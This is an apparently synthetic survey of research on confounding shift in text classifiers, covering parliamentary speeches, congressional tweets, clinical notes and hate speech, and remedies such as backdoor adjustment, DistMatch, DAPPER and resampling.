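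Hirst, Riabinin and colleagues (2014), in *Text to ideology or text to party status?*, extended the study to the European Parliament, where left and right matter more than government and opposition. A classifier distinguished left-wing from right-wing speakers with 78.5% accuracy on the longest documents, compared with about 50% for guessing. Its best cues included words like "unions" and "competitiveness", as well as names of political groups, such as "socialist", which the researchers had left in the text. Political speech therefore contains cues to ideology, but a classifier may not learn them if government status is an easier guide.

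Government status affects tone in Germany too. *Analyzing German Parliamentary Speeches* (2025) reports that the share of negative speeches by the CDU/CSU, the main conservative group, rose sharply when it went into opposition. For a sentiment classifier, this is a natural confounding shift with party as the confounder. However, a model assigned the sentiment labels, so the reported shares include its errors.

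### Why the old speeches are not enough

"Prime" and "liberals" were both typical of conservatives in the 36th Parliament. In the 39th, after the parties had switched roles, "prime" was typical of Liberals, while "liberals" was still typical of Conservatives. The use of "prime" depended on whether the speaker was in government or opposition, and the use of "liberals" depended on party. The earlier speeches of these two parties could not have revealed this difference, because every conservative was then in opposition and every Liberal was in government.

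The methods from the controlled experiments fail here in different ways:

- Subsampling has nothing to train on, because two of the four cells are empty.
- Matching needs a Liberal and a conservative with the same status, and no such pair exists.
- Backdoor adjustment has to estimate how words relate to party among members with the same status, but these members all belong to the same party. Without regularisation, the confounder features would explain the label completely, and every document would get the same prediction. With regularisation, words keep some weight, but the penalty cannot tell a party word from a status word.
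- Enforcing f(X) ⊥ Z | Y changes nothing. Each party has only one status, so every classifier meets the condition.

Outside information could help. The left-wing parties were also in opposition, so the words they shared with the conservatives probably indicated opposition status. But using those words would require an assumption about how all opposition parties speak, and that assumption cannot be tested with training data from only two parties.

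### The learning curve

Landeiro and Culotta started with all the data from the 36th Parliament, then added members of the 39th in steps and refit each classifier after each step. They tested the classifiers on other members of the 39th. The next table shows estimates of how the training data changed. These are based on Hirst and colleagues' counts (156 Liberals and 79 conservatives in the 36th Parliament, 104 Liberals and 130 Conservatives in the 39th) and on the assumption that the added members had the same party mix as the 39th Parliament.

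| Members added | Liberals in opposition | Conservatives in government | Training correlation | Members left after subsampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 0.95 | 8 |
| 58 | 26 | 32 | 0.58 | 104 |
| 191 | 85 | 106 | 0.08 | 316 |

With 5 new members, subsampling was 5 to 15 points more accurate than the other methods. Its classifier can't have learned much from about eight people. It probably did better because the other classifiers had learned from hundreds of speakers to associate status words with what was now the wrong party.

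Strong adjustment began to outperform subsampling at about 58 new members. By then there were enough Liberals in opposition and Conservatives in government to separate party words from status words, and adjustment could also use all the older data. An adjustment strength of 1 worked nearly as well as 10, which was not the case for the Twitter users.

Plain regression and matching improved most slowly, but plain regression eventually caught up with subsampling. At the end of the curve, strong adjustment and joint prediction were about 1 point ahead of subsampling. Joint prediction cannot correct for a confounder, but by then the new members had nearly removed the association from the training data, so little correction was needed.

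Landeiro and Culotta conclude that after a sudden, extreme shift it may be best to discard much of the old data until a modest number of new examples is available. The crossover at 58 comes from a single change of government, so it is not a general threshold.

### Healthcare and party in the US Congress

For the second study, Landeiro and Culotta collected 977,000 tweets by 520 members of Congress from January 2013 to August 2016. The label is the author's party, Republican or Democrat. The confounder is whether the tweet contains a word from a list of healthcare terms. Unlike gender, this confounder can be read from a new document, although the classifiers did not receive it as a separate input at test time.

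The classifiers were trained on four-week periods from the last twelve weeks of 2013 and tested on four-week periods from 2014 to 2016. Each member was classified by averaging the predictions for their tweets. Delta ranged from about −0.1 to 0.4, far less than in the experiments with imposed shifts.

Without a shift, plain regression had an F1 score of 0.785, and strong adjustment scored about the same. At a delta of 0.4, plain regression's score fell to 0.64, and strong adjustment scored about 8 points higher. Adjustment therefore seems to have prevented a little over half of the loss.

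Landeiro and Culotta sampled equal numbers of tweets from each party, so a change in the overall share of Republicans cannot explain the loss. They also made sure that no member in a training set appeared in the matching test set, so a classifier could not score well by recognising individuals.

Neither control holds the wording constant. The training weeks came just after the Affordable Care Act's insurance exchanges opened, so politicians probably discussed healthcare differently then than in 2016. The share of tweets about healthcare could also change. If delta tended to grow with time, the test sets with the largest shift would also have the most unfamiliar vocabulary.

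### How much of the loss is confounding shift?

A rough calculation suggests that the changed association cannot account for the whole fall in F1. When the parties are balanced and the share of healthcare tweets is constant, lowering the correlation by 0.4 raises the share of tweets that contradict the training association by at most 20 percentage points. To lose 14.5 points of accuracy this way, a classifier would have to be about 73 points less accurate on those tweets than on the ones that fit the association. The estimated gap for the Twitter users was about 31 points, which would lower accuracy by only about 6 points.

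If only a tenth of the tweets concerned healthcare, the same change in correlation would move 12% of all tweets from the first kind to the second. Even a classifier that was always right on the first kind and always wrong on the second would lose only 12 points. The comparison is inexact because Landeiro and Culotta report F1 for members, and averaging many slightly biased predictions can change a member's predicted class. Still, changes in the vocabulary, the events or the speakers probably contributed to the loss.

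The 8-point advantage of strong adjustment doesn't isolate confounding shift either. Adjustment reduces the weight of healthcare words, which helps if the parties change how often they tweet about healthcare, but also if the words change meaning or fall out of use.

The accuracies in the four cells allow a better estimate. Let P be the share of documents in each cell and A the classifier's accuracy there, measured on held-out documents from the old period and on documents from the new one. The loss of accuracy is then

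Σ P_old · (A_old − A_new) + Σ (P_old − P_new) · A_new,

where both sums run over the four cells. The first sum is the loss from changes within cells, such as new vocabulary. The second is the loss from the changed mix.

Suppose, with invented numbers and balanced marginals, that accuracy falls from 88% to 80% where party and topic fit the training association, and from 57% to 50% where they don't, while b falls from 0.9 to 0.7 (a delta of 0.4). Overall accuracy then drops from 84.9% to 71.0%. Of the 13.9 points lost, 7.9 come from lower accuracy within cells and 6.0 from the changed mix of cells. This division is not unique, because calculating the effect of the mix with the old accuracies instead of the new ones gives 6.2 points.

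The Congress data contain the labels and topics needed for this calculation, but Landeiro and Culotta report only overall scores. The calculation is impossible for the change of government in Canada, because the 36th Parliament had no Liberals in opposition on whom to measure the classifier's accuracy.

### Other attempts to separate the causes

Researchers can also remove a suspected cue and see how much of the loss disappears. *Mitigation of Diachronic Bias in Fake News Detection Dataset* (Murayama, Wakamiya and Aramaki, 2021) does this with people's names in fake news. In a collection of fact-checked headlines from 2007 to 2015, 69% of the occurrences of "Barack Obama" were in items labelled fake. In a collection of posts about COVID-19, the figure for "Donald Trump" was 98%. Names can therefore predict the label, but these figures don't show whether the rate for any one name changed over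 time.

Murayama and colleagues trained BERT on the older headlines and tested it on the COVID-19 posts. Accuracy was 53.0% on the original text, 66.4% when they deleted all named entities, and 68.9% when they replaced people's names with a position or occupation, such as "President of the United States". Names must therefore account for part of the loss. They may have caused errors because their association with fake news had changed or because many were new to the model. The subject and the type of text also differed between the two collections. On a collection of celebrity news, the same two edits lowered the accuracy of the model trained on headlines from 66% to 59%.

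A classifier can also perform worse when the label changes meaning. *The Congressional Classification Challenge* reports that classifiers transfer poorly between kinds of political text and attributes this to differences in the concepts behind the labels. In that case, correcting for a confounder would not solve the problem.

Fussell, Sundstrom and colleagues (2024), in *Applying machine learning models in multi-institutional studies can generate bias*, trained BERT on 1,216 survey answers from physics students at one university to estimate what share of answers mentioned topics such as small group work. Such estimates tend to be too high when a topic is rare and too low when it is common. To separate this error from other causes, they measured it at the original university in samples where the share of answers mentioning the topic ranged from 10% to 90%, then checked whether other universities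 showed the same error at the same shares.

For small group work, the pattern held at a second university but not at two others, even after allowing for sampling error. The different positive rates cannot explain those failures. Confounding shift between universities cannot explain them either, because all the training answers came from one university, so the model could not learn to associate a university with a label. Differences in how students wrote are a plausible cause, but the new answers also came from a later year and were labelled by a different team. For answers about physics concepts, some samples departed from the expected pattern even at the original university, where only the year and the labelling team changed.

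## Clinical notes pooled from two hospitals

Researchers often pool notes from several hospitals because one hospital rarely has enough labelled notes to train a good classifier. If the hospitals' positive rates differ, words that identify the hospital help predict the label in the pooled data, which they can't do within a single hospital because every note has the same source. A section heading that only one hospital uses then moves the prediction toward that hospital's positive rate.

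Ding and colleagues call this confounding by provenance and trace it to two earlier projects of their own. Howell, Barnes and colleagues (2021) looked for documented goals-of-care discussions in clinical notes and reduced the confounding with backdoor adjustment. Their notes were merged from different services of one institution, so the problem doesn't require two hospitals. Guo, Li and colleagues (2021) used outside data to improve a classifier that detects dementia. Neither project defined the problem formally or measured how a classifier behaves when the positive rates change.

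### The corpus

The later studies use the Social History Annotation Corpus, which contains 4,405 passages about patients' circumstances and habits from clinical notes. Four medical students labelled the passages. Ding and colleagues count a note as positive if it records current or past drug abuse. They chose drug abuse over alcohol, tobacco, employment and housing because its positive rate differed most between the two sources.

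| Source | Patients | Notes | Positive | Positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Washington (UW) | Chronic pain | 2,528 | 1,040 | 41.1% |
| MIMIC-III | Intensive care | 1,877 | 371 | 19.8% |

The odds of drug abuse are 2.8 times as high in notes from UW as in notes from the other source. Ding and colleagues suspect that sampling produced the gap. The corpus's creators used an algorithm to pick 71% of the training notes, favouring those likely to mention risk factors such as substance use and homelessness, and drew the rest at random. The training notes make up 70% of the corpus, so the algorithm picked about half of all the notes. The development and test notes were all drawn at random, so comparing the two sources on those alone would have tested the explanation, but Ding and colleagues pooled all the notes and report only the overall rates.

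One hospital supplies notes on pain patients and the other supplies discharge notes from intensive care. A word can therefore indicate which hospital a note came from because of the patients, the type of document or local writing habits, and the experiments cannot separate these explanations.

### Word indicators and sentence embeddings

In October 2023, Ding and colleagues tested whether backdoor adjustment, which Landeiro and Culotta had applied only to word indicators, also works on embeddings. They used embeddings from Sentence-BERT, a neural network trained to give sentences with similar meanings similar vectors. The version they used turns each note into 384 numbers. They left the network unchanged and fitted a logistic regression to its output.

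Half of the UW notes and a fifth of the MIMIC notes in each training set were positive, which gives a training alpha of 0.4. Ding and colleagues ran each of the 1,287 settings five times. The settings varied the mix of hospitals and the alpha of the test set. The table gives their results at an adjustment strength of 10. The first row is for equal numbers of notes from each source.

| | Word indicators | Sentence-BERT |
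|---|---|---|
| AUPRC with adjustment | 0.90 to 0.94 | 0.87 to 0.93 |
| Effect of adjustment when positives move toward MIMIC | +0.02 to +0.04 | +0.04 to +0.06 |
| Effect of adjustment when positives move toward UW | −0.01 to −0.02 | −0.01 to −0.02 |

Adjustment helped Sentence-BERT more than word indicators because Sentence-BERT's AUPRC fell lower without it, to as low as 0.82 compared with 0.87. Even with adjustment, Sentence-BERT remained more sensitive to the shift. One passage in the paper's discussion mistakenly links very high values of alpha to more positives from UW, but the paper defines alpha so that high values mean more positives from MIMIC.

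The adjustment strength affected the results less than it had for the Twitter users. Strengths of 1 and 100 gave results similar to those for 10, but with more variation between runs.

### Why the direction of the shift matters

Ding and colleagues conclude that adjustment improves performance only when positives move toward the source that had fewer of them in training, and they leave open how widely the method applies. One would expect this asymmetry from a classifier that has learned to associate UW with drug abuse. If UW's positive rate rises further, words that mark UW become better evidence of drug abuse than they were in training, and a classifier that ignores them loses that evidence. If positives move toward MIMIC, the association weakens, then reverses once alpha passes 1.

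The gains are also larger than the losses partly because the association has more room to reverse than to strengthen. With equal numbers of notes from each source, 35% of all notes are positive. The positive rate at MIMIC is 20% in training, so it can fall by at most 20 points, but it rises by 44 points, to about 64%, at the other end of the grid, where alpha is 10. Under the four-cell formula, the difference in accuracy between two classifiers changes linearly with this rate. The difference in AUPRC isn't exactly linear, but a shift more than twice as large should have a larger effect.

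Landeiro and Culotta's plots against delta could not show this asymmetry because they average different shifts that have the same delta. A delta of 0.4 can mean that a positive correlation weakened or that a negative one strengthened. For the Twitter users, biases from 0.1 to 0.9 correspond to correlations from −0.8 to 0.8, so the correlation must change sign whenever delta is above 0.8 or below −0.8.

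If the asymmetry comes from the training association, training on the opposite association should turn it round. In December 2023, Ding and colleagues trained classifiers on sets with an alpha of 3 as well as 1/3, and the slopes of AUPRC against log alpha went from negative to mostly positive. Ding (2024), in *Building Robust Text Classification Models under Provenance Shift*, a doctoral dissertation, repeated the comparison with training alphas of 0.2 and 5. In one case the positive rates at the two sources are 50% and 10%, and in the other they are exchanged. These are the slopes on the hospital notes:

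| Classifier | Trained at alpha 0.2 | Trained at alpha 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Word indicators | −0.047 | 0.048 |
| Word indicators, adjusted | −0.006 | 0.002 |
| Sentence-BERT | −0.083 | 0.064 |
| Sentence-BERT, adjusted | −0.028 | −0.035 |

For unadjusted word indicators, the two slopes are nearly equal in size and opposite in sign, so the training association accounts for nearly all of the effect. For adjusted Sentence-BERT, the slopes have the same sign whichever way the association ran in training, so they must have another cause. Positive notes from one source may be easier to recognise, in which case AUPRC would change with the mix of positives even if the classifier did not use the source, and removing the spurious association would not eliminate the slope.

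Whether to adjust therefore depends on which way the positive rates are likely to move. If selective sampling created the gap in this corpus, the two hospitals' positive rates will probably be closer together in ordinary notes. Alpha would then rise from 0.4 toward 1, the direction in which adjustment starts to help. However, the large gains came from test sets where alpha was well above 1 and MIMIC had by far the higher positive rate, so counting on them would require a reason to expect such a reversal.

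### Frozen Llama 2 embeddings

Language models learn from far more text than any hospital corpus contains, so their embeddings might depend less on the quirks of a particular hospital. The December study tested this with Meta's Llama 2 models, which were current in 2023. Ding and colleagues averaged the model's output over all the words in each note and fitted a logistic regression to the result. They did not retrain the model, so the study tests its embeddings only as fixed inputs.

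They repeated the experiment on hate speech. One source was a set of 41,144 entries, mostly written or altered by annotators, of which 46.1% were hateful. The other was 10,703 sentences from a white supremacist forum. The paper reports that 12.2% of these sentences were hateful, but its own count of 1,196 implies 11.2%.

The table shows slopes at the middle of the three overall positive rates tested, which was 48% for the clinical notes and 44% for hate speech. The training alpha was about 1/3.

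| Input | Notes | Notes, adjusted | Hate speech | Hate speech, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word indicators | −0.024 | −0.001 | −0.041 | −0.002 |
| Sentence-BERT | −0.044 | −0.012 | −0.040 | −0.013 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | −0.024 | 0.001 | −0.039 | −0.017 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | −0.022 | 0.003 | −0.038 | −0.015 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | −0.027 | −0.003 | −0.040 | −0.021 |

According to the abstract, these models have "some out-of-the-box robustness", but according to the results section, their embeddings have "no innate advantage" over word indicators. The numbers fit the second statement better. Averaged over the three positive rates, the slope of the smallest Llama 2 model is shallower than that of word indicators by 0.002 on the notes and 0.003 on hate speech. If the logarithm is to base 10, as in the dissertation, this amounts to about 0.003 AUPRC over a complete reversal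 from 1/3 to 3. The tables give no standard errors, so even the direction of such a small difference is uncertain. Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones.

The claim of robustness holds better against Sentence-BERT than against Llama 2, because Sentence-BERT's slope on the notes was about twice as steep. Both types of embeddings also reached a much higher AUPRC than word indicators on hate speech, an advantage that the slopes do not measure.

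Adjustment flattened the slope of every classifier, but on hate speech it removed about 90% of the slope for word indicators and only half for the smallest Llama 2 model. Ding and colleagues suggest that the source is harder to isolate in embeddings because they mix the meanings of many words. The adjustment strength may also have been wrong for embeddings. It was 10 throughout, but the right strength depends on how many inputs carry traces of the source and how large their values are, and the number of inputs ranged from 384 for Sentence-BERT to 8,192 for the largest Llama 2 model.

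The study left open whether retraining the model would make it more robust. In Ding's dissertation, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, retrained for each task, had slopes of −0.017 and 0.021 on the hospital notes, less than half as steep as those of word indicators. On a third task, recognising distorted thinking in text messages and audio diaries from mental health studies, its slopes were −0.198 and 0.214, steeper than those of word indicators. The hospital task was much easier, with an AUPRC of 0.98 when the training association held. This fits the earlier finding that models rely less on spurious cues when genuine cues are strong.

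### DistMatch: equal positive rates in training

The dissertation also proposes new remedies. DistMatch, short for distribution matching, removes the association between source and label from the training set before any classifier sees it:

1. Find the source with the higher positive rate and leave its documents alone.
2. At the other source, add positive documents until its positive rate is the same.
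3. Discard negative documents from that source until it is back to its original size.

Suppose each hospital has 400 documents, with 200 positives at the first and 40 at the second. DistMatch raises the second hospital's positives from 40 to 200 and cuts its negatives from 360 to 200. The training set stays the same size, whereas subsampling would cut the positives and negatives at each hospital to 40 documents each. But DistMatch also raises the overall positive rate from 30% to 50%, so anyone who needs probabilities has to recalibrate them.

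The simplest way to obtain the 160 extra positives is to copy existing ones. Ding also tried small random edits, such as swapping words or inserting synonyms, and mixup, which creates artificial documents by averaging the features and labels of two real ones. The next table compares ordinary training, backdoor adjustment and DistMatch with mixup on the hospital notes. Each cell gives AUPRC at a training alpha of 0.2, then at 5. RoBERTa is a neural language model that Ding retrained on the notes.

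| Classifier | Association holds | Association reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Word indicators, ordinary | 0.97, 0.96 | 0.91, 0.90 |
| Word indicators, backdoor adjustment | 0.95, 0.95 | 0.94, 0.95 |
| Word indicators, DistMatch | 0.97, 0.95 | 0.93, 0.93 |
| Sentence-BERT, ordinary | 0.96, 0.94 | 0.84, 0.84 |
| Sentence-BERT, backdoor adjustment | 0.93, 0.89 | 0.90, 0.94 |
| Sentence-BERT, DistMatch | 0.93, 0.92 | 0.91, 0.92 |
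| RoBERTa, ordinary | 0.97, 0.91 | 0.91, 0.87 |
| RoBERTa, DistMatch | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.95, 0.96 |

DistMatch helped every classifier when the association reversed, and usually hurt them slightly when the association held. Backdoor adjustment did slightly better than DistMatch on word indicators under reversal. But DistMatch works with any classifier, including neural networks, for which Ding had no version of backdoor adjustment.

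Rephrasing documents with a large language model worked less well. Ding used Llama 3.1 405B to rephrase 800 texts from the mental health data. It produced nothing usable for 37, mostly because it refused to rewrite distressing content. The other rephrasings often lost the distorted thinking that made the originals positive. A classifier trained on original texts gave nearly half of the rephrased positives a very low score. Another classifier could easily tell rephrased texts from originals. Since DistMatch adds only positives, and only to one source, the model's style could become a new spurious cue.

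As a comparison, Ding also enlarged the whole training set with randomly edited copies, without matching the positive rates. For RoBERTa, this reduced the average slope by 77%, more than any other method, but the slope was flatter because the classifier did badly almost everywhere. Average AUPRC with the association intact fell from 0.81 to 0.58.

### TAPER and DAPPER: subtracting the source from the weights

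The other new remedies change a neural network after training. They build on the task vectors of Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues. A task vector is the list of changes that training on a task makes to a model's weights, and such lists can be added and subtracted. Ding's first method, TAPER (Task Arithmetic for Provenance Effect Reduction), has four steps:

1. Train a copy of a pretrained model to predict the label, and subtract the original weights from the new ones. The resulting task vector contains the task and, unintentionally, the source.
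2. Train another copy on the same documents to predict the source, and calculate its task vector in the same way.
3. Multiply the second vector by a scaling factor, λ, and subtract it from the first.
4. Add the result to the original weights.

Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary training. For Llama 2, Ding trained only a small set of added matrices. The products of these matrices are the changes in the weights and can be used directly as task vectors.

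TAPER always codes the same source as 1, although the choice affects the result. The label classifier learns to give higher scores to documents from the source with the higher positive rate. If the source classifier codes that source as 1, its vector contains a similar tendency, so subtracting the vector cancels the tendency in the label classifier. With the opposite coding, subtraction should strengthen it. DAPPER, the dominance-aligned version, therefore always codes the source with the higher positive rate as 1.

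The results only partly support this reasoning. On hate speech, with a training alpha of 0.2 and a reversed association, Llama 2 scored 0.76 after ordinary training, 0.73 with DAPPER at λ = 1, and 0.46 with TAPER, which used the opposite coding. But at the same training alpha, TAPER slightly improved RoBERTa on all three tasks.

Ding tried values of λ from 0 to 2 and selected the one with the highest AUPRC when the association was reversed. Setting λ to 0 is ordinary training, so the selected value cannot do worse than ordinary training on that test. Averaging the best values from the other two tasks is a fairer way to choose λ, and it did nearly as well in most cases. RoBERTa generally needed a λ of about 1, and Llama 2 only 0.2 to 0.4.

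DAPPER moderately reduced the harm from a reversal for RoBERTa. Average AUPRC under reversal rose from 0.67 to 0.73, or about 10%, compared with the baseline RoBERTa model from the DAPPER experiments. The dissertation's summary reports a 26% improvement, but that figure uses the RoBERTa model from the DistMatch experiments as the baseline, which did much worse on two of the tasks. On the hospital notes, RoBERTa with DAPPER reached 0.94 and 0.87, while a logistic regression on word indicators with backdoor adjustment scored 0.93 in both cases.

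Llama 2 with DAPPER scored highest on almost every task when the association reversed. The next table shows the same models' results when the association held.

| Task and training alpha | Ordinary: holds | Ordinary: reversed | DAPPER: holds | DAPPER: reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted thinking, 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| Distorted thinking, 5 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| Hate speech, 0.2 | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
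| Hate speech, 5 | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| Hospital notes, 0.2 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Hospital notes, 5 | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

In the first four rows, DAPPER reversed the classifier's source bias instead of removing it, so the classifier did well when the association reversed and badly when it stayed the same. In each of these rows, the lower of the two DAPPER scores is below the lower of the two ordinary scores. Selecting λ on the reversed test favors this opposite bias, because it produces the best score there. Selecting λ by the lower of the two scores would probably have led to a smaller value.

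On the hospital notes, DAPPER improved the score under reversal by 0.01 to 0.02 and barely lowered it otherwise, but the reversal had lowered a retrained Llama 2 model's score by only 0.02 to 0.03 to begin with. At the default λ = 1, however, Llama 2's score under reversal fell from 0.96 to 0.57 for a training alpha of 0.2 and from 0.95 to 0.71 for an alpha of 5. Half of the test notes were positive, so a random ranking would have scored about 0.50.

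## A comparison of remedies in fine-tuned transformers

Ding's dissertation tested a handful of remedies, several of them new. In June 2026, Tan and colleagues presented DeconDTN-Toolkit, a software package for simulating confounding shift and testing remedies. For it, they compared ordinary training with 17 other methods on six tasks, using the smaller, uncased version of BERT, a 2018 language model. They fine-tuned this model, so training on the labelled documents changed its weights, whereas Ding's earlier work used frozen embeddings.

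### Six tasks and one protocol

In the first three tasks the confounder is the source of the document. In the others it is some other attribute.

| Label | Confounder | Documents available | Documents sampled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse | Hospital | 4,405 | 2,162 |
| Death in hospital | Route of admission | 16,282 | 1,697 |
| Hate speech | Dataset | 51,847 | 6,996 |
| Death in hospital | Patient's sex | 25,880 | 3,681 |
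| One sentence does not follow from another | Fiction or another genre | 392,702 | 62,120 |
| Toxic comment | Whether the comment mentions Black people | 447,998 | 8,207 |

"Source" has a loose meaning in the second task, where all the notes come from the same intensive care database. The two sources are emergency admissions and patients who arrived by referral or normal delivery.

In the training and validation data, 20% of documents are positive at one value of the confounder and 80% at the other, so log alpha is −0.6. Log alpha in the test sets ranges from −1 to 1. The two most important test sets are the matched test at −0.6, which keeps the training rates, and the reversed test at 0.6, which swaps them.

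For each method and task, Tan and colleagues tried 16 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate, and kept the one with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation data. They then trained with those settings using five random seeds. In each run they saved ten copies of the network at successive stages of training, called checkpoints, and chose one by the same validation score. They trained every method on the same documents for a given seed.

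### Groups are sources

Worst-group accuracy here means the lower of the accuracies at the two values of the confounder. The appendix fits this reading, since it lists scores for each source and for the worst source. The gap between the matched and reversed tests also fits, because worst-cell accuracy would not change with the mix.

Other benchmarks do use cells. *WILDS* (2020) scores a model by its lowest accuracy across 16 groups, formed from eight demographic identities and two labels. Tan and colleagues prepare the online comments as *WILDS* does but score models differently, so a score of 0.70 on those comments means something different in the two benchmarks.

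The definition also affects how well validation works. A classifier that recognises only the source and always predicts the more common label there would be right for 80% of documents at each source in the validation data and 20% in the reversed test. Its worst-cell accuracy would be zero in both. A classifier that is right for 75% of documents in every cell would be far more robust, but it would score lower on the validation measure that Tan and colleagues used. They had recorded the confounder in the validation data, so they could have used worst-cell accuracy without any new labels.

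### Ordinary training from start to finish

With ordinary training, accuracy on the matched test was high early on. Accuracy on the reversed test rose slowly or fell as training went on, and it did not approach matched-test accuracy at any checkpoint. This gap appeared in all six tasks.

Tan and colleagues tested whether training could be stopped before the network relies heavily on the source. They chose the checkpoint that did best on the reversed test itself (oracle selection), and even that checkpoint performed poorly. Ordinary validation is unlikely to find a better one, because oracle selection uses labelled data from the future, which nobody has in practice. The result is consistent with LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof that a network can learn a simple shortcut before the real rule.

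Across seeds, a high matched score did not reliably indicate a high reversed score. In many benchmarks, models that do better on familiar data also do better on new data, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) reports that this pattern can depend on pooling the test data. In chest X-ray diagnosis, for example, models with better overall performance did worse on patients with certain conditions. For a given network, log alpha was a much better guide than the matched score, as the nearly straight lines on the three source tasks showed.

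### The families of remedy

**Resampling** removes the association between label and confounder from the training data. Downsampling, which Landeiro and Culotta tested under the name subsampling, keeps 40% of the data when the positive rates are 20% and 80%, or about 520 of the 1,300 training notes in the drug abuse task. Upsampling keeps all the data but draws each document with a rare combination of label and confounder four times as often as one with a common combination.

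**Augmentation** creates new training examples. Mixup, which Ding also used in DistMatch, blends two random documents and their labels. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) describes LISA as choosing pairs that share either the label or the confounder, but not both. This choice also makes the training mix more balanced, and Tan and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that the balance may explain some of LISA's success.

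**Distribution matching** penalizes differences between sources in the network's internal representations. MMD compares the representations' averages after a mathematical transformation, and CORAL compares how their features vary together.

**Adversarial training** has a similar aim but uses a second network, which is trained to predict the source from the representation while the main network is trained to make that prediction fail. DANN is the basic version. CDANN also gives the second network the label, so it targets differences between sources among documents with the same label.

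**Invariant risk minimisation** (IRM) aims to learn a representation on which the same final classifier is best at every source. This aim is doubtful when the positive rates differ between sources. In the two-word example, 95% of texts containing the genuine cue g are positive at one value of Z and 21% at the other, so the best classifier based on g alone also differs. IRM would therefore penalise g, even though a robust classifier needs it.

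**Group-robust training** minimises the loss on the worst group instead of the average loss. GroupDRO does this by giving more weight to the group with the highest current loss. Tan and colleagues used the two sources as groups. A classifier that recognises only the source is equally accurate on both, so reweighting them would do little to correct it. If the four cells were the groups, the two rare cells would get more weight. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) found that the choice of groups can determine whether GroupDRO and resampling raise or lower worst-group accuracy.

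**Two-stage training** starts with an ordinary classifier and then corrects it. Just Train Twice (JTT) gives extra weight to the documents the first classifier got wrong. It relies on many of these errors being in the rare cells, so it needs no record of the confounder during training. Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) freezes the network and retrains only its last layer on a balanced subset, here taken from the training data.

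### Scores on the reversed test

The table gives worst-group accuracy on the reversed test for ordinary training and ten of the remedies, averaged over five seeds.

| Method | Drug abuse | Death (admission) | Hate speech | Death (sex) | Entailment | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| Upsampling | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
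| Downsampling | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| LISA | 0.87 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| DFR | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Mixup | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| MMD | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| CDANN | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| IRM | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| GroupDRO | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.52 |
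| JTT | 0.87 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.52 |

On the three source tasks, ordinary training averaged 0.57, upsampling 0.64, downsampling 0.65, LISA 0.62 and DFR 0.60. The other methods fell between 0.56 and 0.59. The differences were larger on the attribute tasks, where ordinary training averaged 0.38, upsampling 0.56, downsampling 0.62, LISA 0.60 and DFR 0.52, and no other method exceeded 0.42.

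Standard deviations across seeds were mostly between 0.02 and 0.06, so many of the small differences are probably noise. In the drug abuse task, ordinary training scored 0.83 ± 0.03 and several quite different remedies scored 0.87. The difference is much clearer in the toxicity task, where ordinary training scored 0.51 ± 0.05 and downsampling scored 0.72 ± 0.02. Downsampling beat upsampling by only 0.01 on average in the source tasks, but by 0.07 on entailment, where standard deviations were 0.02 or less.

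The ordinary scores follow the pattern of the two-word example. Notes often mention drug abuse directly, so the genuine cue is strong and a reversal does limited harm. Ordinary training did worst on death in hospital, which is hard to predict from early notes, whereas words such as "he" and "she" reveal the patient's sex. The entailment score may partly reflect the classifier's design. Tan and colleagues encoded the two sentences separately and then combined the results, so BERT never processed them together. This may have made the real relation between the sentences harder to learn.

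### What resampling repaired

On the harder tasks, a remedy can raise the score without producing a useful classifier. Random guessing is right half the time at each source, but with about 170 test notes for each route of admission, its worst-group accuracy would average about 0.48, because the score is the lower of two noisy figures. Downsampling scored 0.47 on that task, so it only improved the classifier from misleading to barely informative.

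The AUPRC scores in the appendix help explain the gains. Tan and colleagues calculated AUPRC on the reversed test both for all documents together and as an average of the scores for each source.

| Method | Source tasks, pooled | Source tasks, by source | Attribute tasks, pooled | Attribute tasks, by attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| Upsampling | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.65 | 0.70 |
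| Downsampling | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| LISA | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

Resampling clearly improved the ranking of all documents together but hardly changed the ranking within each source, so the ordinary network seems to have learned almost as much about the label as the resampled one. The ordinary network's main fault was that it scored every document from one source higher than an equally convincing document from the other. If the source of a new document is known, separate decision thresholds for the two sources might recover much of the lost accuracy, although setting them would require some labelled documents from the new setting. Tan and colleagues assume that the source is unknown when the classifier is used, which rules this out.

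### Does resampling really win?

Tan and colleagues conclude that changing the training distribution is the most effective strategy. Their results support this for the tasks they built, but the design favours resampling because they created the association by drawing documents from the four cells in unequal proportions, and downsampling restores equal proportions. A natural shift may also bring new wording, which balancing the old documents could not correct for.

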